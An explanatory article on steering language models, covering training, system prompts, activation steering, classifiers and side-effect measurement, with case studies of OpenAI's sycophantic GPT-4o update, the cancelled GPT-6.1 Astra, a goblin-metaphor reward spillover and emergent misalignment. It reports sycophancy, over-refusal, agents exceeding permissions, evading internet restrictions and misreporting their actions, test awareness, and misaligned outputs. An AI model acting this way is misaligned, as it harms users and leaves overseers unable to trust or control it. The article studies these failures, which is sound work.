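# Model steering in large language models: the trade-offs between controllability, helpfulness and unintended side effects

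## What it means to steer a deployed language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each based on what came before. Steering a model means deliberately changing its behavior after basic training, for example to make it warmer, less wordy, or unwilling to help with certain kinds of requests. Companies that run chatbots do this routinely, and researchers do it on smaller models that anyone can download. Both groups repeatedly find that a change aimed at one behavior tends to affect others as well.

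A developer first pretrains the model on a large amount of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its weights, billions of stored numbers, to improve its predictions. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two stages that follow for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and how heavily OpenAI counts each one shapes the model's final behavior.

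When the finished model runs, each token enters it as a list of numbers. The model passes that list through a stack of layers (28 in one small model that researchers often use, 48 in another), and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. These lists are the model's activations. The model uses the last list to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

### Where developers can intervene

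Further training changes the model's weights. The model's owner can always do it, and so can anyone with enough hardware if the weights are public. Customers of closed models depend on the owner's fine-tuning service. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. Training is also slower than other steering methods. For a ChatGPT update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates the result before launch. Developers can finely adjust how much each reward signal counts, but they learn the effects only after the training run. Users may not notice that the model has changed. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its release notes had too little information about one such update.

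A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Anyone who builds a product on a model through its API, the interface other software uses to send it requests, can write one. Users can get some of the same effect by putting instructions in their own messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *System prompts* that its apps send such a prompt at the start of every conversation and that it revises the text periodically.

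System prompts are attractive mainly because developers can change them quickly. One Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI wanted to soften the effects of a ChatGPT update and changed the system prompt within hours. Restoring the earlier model, which it began the next day, took about 24 hours. Anthropic has also used the prompt as a stopgap. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic addressed most of this by editing the prompt on its website and left the training fix to future models. A developer can write "be slightly more formal", but as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, prompting has no explicit mechanism for continuously adjusting the strength of a behavior. The public can see only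 some system prompts. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search off, and does not publish the others.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It takes effect from the next token onward, and a single number sets its strength. Researchers can steer any model whose weights they can download, but API customers cannot access the activations, as the engineer Goedecke notes on his blog. He thinks the big laboratories, which do have access, mostly train the model instead. Users cannot see when a model is being steered, and Anthropic at first listed steering vectors among the hidden limits it placed on Claude Fable 5, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes.

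The last channel is the classifier, a smaller AI system outside the model that checks requests and answers for certain topics. When one of Fable 5's new classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a less capable Claude model, which is called a fallback, and the user is notified. The API instead blocks the request by default and gives the category of reason, though developers can opt in to the fallback. These notices make classifiers the most visible channel, at least as Anthropic runs them.

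Only the company that hosts the model controls these classifiers. They act on a request immediately, but changing what they block takes weeks, and each change flags a different set of harmless requests. After Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a stricter cybersecurity classifier in June, the company acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. By September, Anthropic had loosened the restrictions somewhat, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

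### How the goals conflict

Controllability is how reliably and precisely a developer or user can produce the behavior they ask for. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, test precision by setting the same goal at three levels of detail. From coarsest to finest, the model should express autonomy, express it by describing choices as self-made, and use the word "self-authored". Helpfulness is how well the model's answers serve the user's actual task. The target effect is the change a developer wants from steering. Any other change in behavior or ability is a side effect, even if the developer foresaw and accepted it.

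Suppose someone pastes a blood test into Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and asks what a high liver value means. The question is harmless, but Anthropic launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, because the knowledge that helps a researcher develop a medicine can also help somebody build a weapon. The question therefore quite probably triggers the classifier, and a weaker model answers it. The steering has its intended effect of keeping Fable 5's biological ability out of reach of malicious users. Control is also good, since the classifier works as designed, but the patient gets a worse answer.

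According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose a broad classifier, which let it release the model weeks or months earlier than a careful one would have. Its staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should catch, including detailed descriptions of benign uses, and retraining it on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, fell by about 85%. Lab results and questions about symptoms should now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model. The conflict is therefore much smaller, although professional biologists are still restricted.

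Training produces the same conflict even without a classifier. In 2026, Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also had a higher rate of over-refusal (declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones).

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences in 2022, people liked its answers better but its scores fell on some public language tests, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. OpenAI reduced the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning. Such a loss became known as the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score on general tests before safety training minus the score after, so a fall from 70 to 67 is a tax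 of three points. Also in 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained assistants on separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and found the two goals in tension, since an assistant can avoid harm quite well by being evasive.

Later work confirmed that the tax exists but disagreed about whether it can be avoided. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls it inevitable, citing losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety went with a larger loss of ability. "Inevitable" looks too strong, because other studies found that a small amount of safety data improved refusals with little loss of ability, and that problems came from using too much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added examples of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text and saw only a marginal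 effect on general abilities. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the tax to training a model to imitate whole answers it did not write. This disturbs the model's reasoning throughout, even though only a few tokens in an answer decide whether it is safe. The size of the tax seems to depend on the data and the method, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

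### Building a steering vector

The simplest form of activation steering needs only averages. A researcher collects texts that show a behavior and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations at one layer. Call the average over the first set μ₊ and the average over the second μ₋. The steering vector is the difference between them:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

While the model writes, the researcher adds this vector to each activation h at that layer, multiplied by a steering strength α:

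h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. In this example, the behavior is enthusiasm, and two enthusiastic texts give activations of (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two flat texts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). When the model writes a new text, its activation is (2, 1). At a strength of 0.5, the steered activation is (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 1.5), which lies between the two enthusiastic examples. At a strength of 2, it is (8, 3). No example had a first number above 5, so the later layers receive an input unlike any in the sample, and there is no particular reason to expect sensible text from them.

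If the second number tracks the length of the answer, and the enthusiastic texts happened to be longer, the subtraction puts both enthusiasm and length into v. Turning up the enthusiasm then makes the answers longer too. Side effects of this sort come from the examples, so better-matched pairs of texts would remove some of them. Others may come from how the model represents related ideas.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use a slightly more careful method. They scale each vector to a length of one, so that α means the same thing for every behavior, then multiply it by a factor that evens out differences between layers. They choose a layer near the middle of the range where steering works, such as layer 16 of 34 in one model, and add the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer. Before measuring anything else, they look for the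 widest range of strengths at which the text does not degenerate. The upper limit matters because, in a study of 50 behaviors, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that the expression of a trait rises with steering strength up to a point and then falls.

Simple averages also give coarse control. On the three-level test of Xu and colleagues, a difference-of-means vector in Gemma-2-9B scored 2.76 out of 4 at the coarsest level and 0.07 at the finest, where the answer had to contain a specific word or marker. A researcher can add two vectors at once, but their combined effect on behavior is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

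### Measuring the side effects

Researchers measure what steering changes by running the same tests on the model with and without it. Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, so a positive difference means the model did worse with steering. They test knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and reasoning with MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Such tests are easy to score because they have right answers.

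Writing quality has no answer key, so a second language model acts as judge. In their study the judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, and the same for how clearly the answer expresses the target concept and for whether it addresses the user's instruction. One summary number combines the three scores C (concept), I (instruction) and F (fluency) as a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

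An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is set to zero, so a method gets no credit for gibberish that is full of the right concept. Judge models make mistakes, so careful studies check them. Ong and colleagues had a judge from another model family re-score a subset of their answers, and the two judges' rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

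Measuring safety requires two figures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. An over-refusal test counts refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Either figure alone is easy to misread, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless. These tests also take more resources to run than MMLU, so Yang and colleagues ran MMLU for all 500 of the concepts they steered toward but the refusal tests for only 50. Their evidence on safety is therefore narrower than their evidence on knowledge.

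Developers find only the side effects they test for, so checking reasoning alone can miss large changes in how a model treats users. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models toward one goal at a time, such as less bias or fewer invented facts, and then measured changes in the models' other behaviors. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on the other tests. It counts improvements as well as losses because they consider any unplanned change a failure of control. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Social behaviors, such as how readily the models agreed with users, changed far more, with a worst decline of 76%.

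## Two OpenAI updates that improved one quality and worsened another

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on, that was meant to make its default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. Seventeen months later, OpenAI tested a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. It was also less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI cancelled it before launch.

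### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had been revising GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. The April 2025 update began reaching users on Thursday, April 24, and finished rolling out on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and had restored the previous version of GPT-4o by about Tuesday.

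The updated model's flattery was the less serious problem. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first account, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully recognized how people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

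The update bundled several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, long before they find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favors the more agreeable answer. Training on these ratings can therefore make a model more agreeable without anyone intending it.

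Users have not yet rated the answers that a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model to predict how people would rate them. OpenAI did not explain in either account how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into scores, or how much weight it gave them.

### How an added reward can reverse a ranking

A hypothetical example shows how such a signal can do damage even when the other rewards don't change. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they plan to quit their job tomorrow and put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and asks what it thinks. During training, the model writes two answers. In the candid one, it asks how long the savings would last and suggests seeing the restaurant's accounts first, while in the agreeable one it congratulates the person on their courage.

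The main reward, which stands for everything OpenAI already counted, gives the candid answer 0.8 and the agreeable one 0.6. Predicted user approval runs the other way, at 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the agreeable one. The developer combines the two in a weighted sum, where w is the share of the total that goes to approval:

score = (1 − w) × main reward + w × approval

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Agreeable answer | Higher score |
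|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Agreeable |

The two answers tie at a weight of one third, where both score 0.70. Above that weight, training makes the congratulations more likely and the questions about money less likely. The main reward still favors the candid answer by 0.2, but the congratulations' lead in approval now outweighs that. This roughly matches OpenAI's belief that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

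OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial when its staff tested it separately. The example shows how this is possible. With the weight on approval at 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.08. Suppose that two further changes, to memory and to the training data, each add 0.05 to the agreeable answer's score. Either of them alone, without the approval term, only cuts the candid answer's original lead from 0.20 to 0.15. A developer who tests the changes one at a time therefore sees the candid answer win each test, but with all three in place, the agreeable answer wins by 0.76 to 0.74.

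It is less clear how well this explanation fits the real update. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On May 2 it named several changes, said each "may have played a part", and called this an early assessment. It could have tested this by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and comparing the results, but it reported no such experiment. The thumbs signal is the most plausible cause, because OpenAI had seen user feedback favor agreeable answers, but how much it contributed is unknown. The evidence that memory contributed is weaker, because OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

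### Why the update shipped anyway

OpenAI put each new version of GPT-4o through several kinds of checks. Its offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions run without users, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred side by side, and how much they used the product. People seemed to like the new version.

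The A/B test was weak here because it counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training rewards, so a model trained on those rewards should do well on it. Small samples and averages also hide rare harm. Suppose one user in a thousand is at a point in their life where uncritical encouragement could do real damage. A test on 10,000 people would include about ten such users, too few to move the average much, but there would be half a million among 500 million weekly users.

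The warning came from staff who talked with each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally called vibe checks. Some of them reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, though people at OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet reached the people who decided on releases.

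OpenAI had good test results, but a few experienced people felt vaguely uneasy about the model. The company released it anyway, mainly because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The decision to launch was harder to get right at the time than it looks in hindsight. Testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many models, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. The lack of a test for flattery is harder to excuse. Good scores in mathematics and coding reveal little about how a model treats people, as the *SteeringSafety* experiments also suggest. OpenAI knew about the risk, so it could have delayed the launch long enough to write some questions where the flattering answer is wrong.

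### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems, including hallucination (made-up facts), deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. Its blocking safety tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while it had used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress. It committed to blocking launches based on rough measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests and planned to let volunteers try some models before general release. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

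In its first account, OpenAI also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let people choose among several default personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million people. Offering more personalities later caused another problem, when a reward meant for one of them spread a habit of mentioning goblins to the others.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given after ten seconds, because a person who followed bad advice may later find out that it was bad. Using it would not solve every problem, though, because someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for reassurance may be satisfied with it for months.

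### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026 OpenAI was selling models that work as agents, using other programs to carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. It launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and two more GPT-6 models a few weeks later. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. On September 28, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

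The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without human help. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described as giving up on a task when it becomes difficult. But she told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, pushing ahead without asking the user and at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

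An invented example shows how close these behaviors are. Someone asks an agent to move a small company's website to a new server, but the old server rejects the password. A lazy agent reports the failure and stops. A persistent agent that stays within its instructions tries the other routes it has permission to use, then asks for a new password if they fail. An agent with the scope problem might log in with an administrator's password it found in an old file. If it then reports that the move went smoothly, the website works, but the owner doesn't know that the agent used the administrator's account.

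Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, quotes Jain as saying that developers have to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". She was describing a balance that every such model needs, so her remark does not establish that OpenAI caused the model's other problems by training out its laziness. Several things about GPT-6.1 Astra may have changed at once, as they had with GPT-4o.

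The trade-off also fits the decline in asking for permission much better than the decline in honesty. Asking for permission interrupts the work, so a reward for finishing tasks could directly teach a model to ask less. Honesty need not interrupt anything, because the agent can finish the move first and mention the password afterward. A reward could still discourage honesty if the grader relies on the agent's own report and marks it down for admitting problems, but it is unknown whether anything like this happened at OpenAI. Activation steering experiments are better suited to the general question than a product release, because researchers can raise only a model's initiative and measure what else changes.

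According to the Chinese journalist 鲍, in *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, Jain said OpenAI would look for the cause at every stage of the model's development. In particular, it would investigate whether its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, encourage the right behavior. OpenAI gave up this version but planned to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models on the result.

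In November, OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models would give better results on demanding tasks with less text. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's safety findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and was not reassured. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how far a model does what people want, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

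OpenAI released a model with a weakness in honest reporting less than two months after cancelling another partly over honesty. The released model could still be an improvement on the cancelled one, because the published comparison is only with GPT-6 Astra. Its fault may also be less serious, since failing to mention an obstacle is a narrower problem than misreporting one's actions in general. Mowshowitz, who already considered GPT-6 Astra pretty misaligned, is more pessimistic. He argues that as the challenge grows and tests become more misleading, a similar score means the company is falling behind. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which gives his argument some support. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, launch decisions based on those tests are less reliable.

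### The two release decisions compared

OpenAI had much more relevant measurements in 2026 than when it launched the GPT-4o update, which had no launch test for the behavior that went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3 for GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, covers tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users about coding work, along with a test built around a broken search tool. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The researchers therefore had test results showing that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in these areas, while the testers of GPT-4o had only a feeling to go on.

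It is less clear how much worse the model did. Jain described the regressions in words, and neither Pearl nor 鲍 gives a score, so their accounts don't show what the standard was or how far the model fell short of it. Jain's phrase that it "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, but she was speaking for a company with an interest in sounding calm.

In both cases OpenAI itself had the power to stop the release. In 2025 the company weighed expert testers' doubts against the A/B results and overruled them. In 2026 it acted on researchers' concerns, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o episode, when it listed deception among the problems that could block a launch. The new rules were probably not the only reason for the cancellation, because other events had also given OpenAI reasons to avoid releasing an agent that exceeds its permissions, whatever its test scores. Over the summer,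 OpenAI's agents had got into other organizations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models after one agent got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, though GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate model, as 鲍 notes. On the day of the cancellation, Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards from a third party.

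OpenAI cancelled the model the day before its yearly developer conference, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought the company could have announced it there. Customers had to wait perhaps six weeks, until GPT-6.2 arrived, for a model that wrote better and was more capable as an agent. They could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the loss was fairly small.

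They were spared an agent that might do things they had not agreed to and then misreport them. Pearl thinks this could have been catastrophic for people who let such models operate their computers, and recalls an AI researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her entire inbox without permission. He also stresses that OpenAI describes a faulty product, not a model with a new tendency to go rogue. Such faults are harder to undo than flattery. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, although it could not take back the advice that people had already followed. Restoring an older model does not recover deleted emails, and a user who has received a false report may not know that anything is missing.

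Cancelling a model's public release protects only the public, and only from that model. According to OpenAI, most of the incidents known by then involved internal models it never planned to sell. Jain seemed to accept this limitation when she said, in the statement Ray quotes, that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or in a product.

### Whether users prefer agreeable and persistent models

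Someone could object that OpenAI overrode its own customers. People in the A/B test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and users' thumbs ratings also tended to favor agreeable answers. People also pay for agents that persist, since one that gives up at the first error is of little use. If helpfulness means serving the user, a developer that makes its model less pleasant or more hesitant than users want is substituting its own preferences for theirs.

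The test users' preference for the update is some evidence in its favor, and OpenAI did not claim that they had been wrong to like it. But user feedback also helped convince the company, within two days of the full release, that the update had gone wrong. The same kind of answer can please people in a short trial and bother them once they notice that the model praises every idea they have. OpenAI wrote that sycophantic interactions can be unsettling and cause distress. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which gave no figures for how strongly the test users preferred the update or how many people complained later. Its account is somewhat more credible because it benefits from popular products and still withdrew a version that had tested well, although public embarrassment also gave it a reason to do so.

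The A/B test also recorded only which answers people liked when they read them, whereas advice about quitting a job has to serve the person for much longer. Letting users choose a personality addresses part of the objection, because a model can have a warmer tone without approving of every plan. But the people who most want approval may be the ones it harms, so a choice of personalities is a poor remedy for a model that validates doubts and fuels anger.

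GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, so there is no similar record of users' opinions of it. Their ratings would have been hard to trust. A customer who reads that a task is complete will probably press thumbs-up, even if the report is false, unless they have already noticed. It is easier to give customers the persistent agent they want without this model's faults. Those who want fewer interruptions can give an agent wider permission at the start, so it can keep working within what they agreed to. They need honest reports to decide how much permission to give.

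## How a reward for one ChatGPT personality changed the others

For a time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI trained its models for this personality with a reward signal that it applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The signal turned out to favor metaphors about goblins and other creatures, and these metaphors then became more common in answers to users who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the metaphors from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

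Stray mentions of goblins are harmless, but researchers have found the same kind of spread in models they trained only to write insecure code. Those models went on to praise Nazis and recommend poisoning a husband.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI first clearly noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked them to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming, and use of a rare word can almost triple without many people noticing.

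The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt explains some of the difference, since it told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", so the concentration shows that Nerdy was involved but not that training was the cause.

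OpenAI next used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the Nerdy reward tended to score the creature answers higher. This is strong evidence that the reward favored those answers, because both groups dealt with the same tasks. However, OpenAI did not say how much higher the scores were.

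The reward still did not explain goblins in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if goblins went from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.03% of the others, both rates would have tripled, but goblins would still be far more common in Nerdy answers.

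### From a reward to the next round of training

OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop. For example, someone using Nerdy might ask why a program keeps crashing, and during training the model might write two equally correct answers, one of which blames a goblin in the memory. The Nerdy reward scores that answer slightly higher for its playfulness, and training makes the whole answer more likely, including the mention of a goblin. Because the model uses the same weights for every personality, the change can also affect answers where nobody asked for playfulness.

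The model now mentions goblins more often in the answers it produces during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. The model then mentions goblins even more often, and its later answers supply more examples, so the habit can grow without any further reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

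There is good evidence that the reward favored creatures, but weaker evidence that it caused creature mentions to spread more widely. Mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt would also have risen together if something else in the training had encouraged both. OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, in which case the reward perhaps amplified it. The obvious test is to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often goblins appear in ordinary answers, but OpenAI reported no such test.

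It is also unclear how much the recycled examples contributed. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy but still mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, as expected if the loop was reinforcing the habit. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the reward itself may still have contributed.

A similar case makes the general mechanism more believable. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model that writes its own software tools. Early in training, code split into several helper functions tended to earn high rewards because it worked better. The model then wrote elaborate helpers even where they broke a naming rule that the tools depended on. The problem barely showed in the overall reward, and the researchers found it by tracking naming errors separately. Their explanation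 of what the model learned is also an interpretation, but it resembles OpenAI's.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction, which appeared twice, was never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

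This was a sensible stopgap, and its exception still lets programmers get help with a game about trolls. OpenAI also published a command for removing it. The fix was harder on people who liked Nerdy, because they lost the whole personality.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, accidentally found a much more serious case of training that affected behavior it didn't target. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they collected 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. A typical request was for a function that copies a file. Nothing in the data labeled the code as insecure. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on these examples, then asked the models questions unrelated to programming.

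The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers, meaning ones hostile to people or their interests, 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Its answers included a wish that it could kill humans who were dangerous to it and, for someone tired of her husband, a suggestion of muffins laced with antifreeze. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers named this effect of fine-tuning emergent misalignment. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code.

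*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts two control experiments that help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the insecure answers when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a class on security. The flawed code was identical, so the difference must lie in the requests. Betley's group suggested that unrequested flaws point to an assistant that means harm, whereas requested ones can be explained without assuming malice. OpenAI researchers later proposed that models pick up many personas in pretraining, and that such fine-tuning strengthens a bad one. Quanta Magazine quotes Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, as saying that his group had no full explanation.

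Betley's group also produced the effect with numbers that have sinister associations, such as 666, and researchers at Imperial College London did so with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. More recent work suggests the effect is less uniform than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is very sensitive to small details of the training data. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

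The broadest recent comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception and discrimination, on questions outside each dataset's subject. If r is the rate of a bad behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

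A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible increase. Overall average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, but the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception.

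Their results also cast doubt on the usual test, a set of eight questions that most studies reuse from the original experiment. The models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. A developer who relied on the eight questions would have missed this change.

### Misalignment that returns on cue

Training data usually contains a few bad examples among many good ones, and earlier work had suggested that good data prevents or reverses emergent misalignment. In a 2026 follow-up, Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the original questions less than 0.4% of the time.

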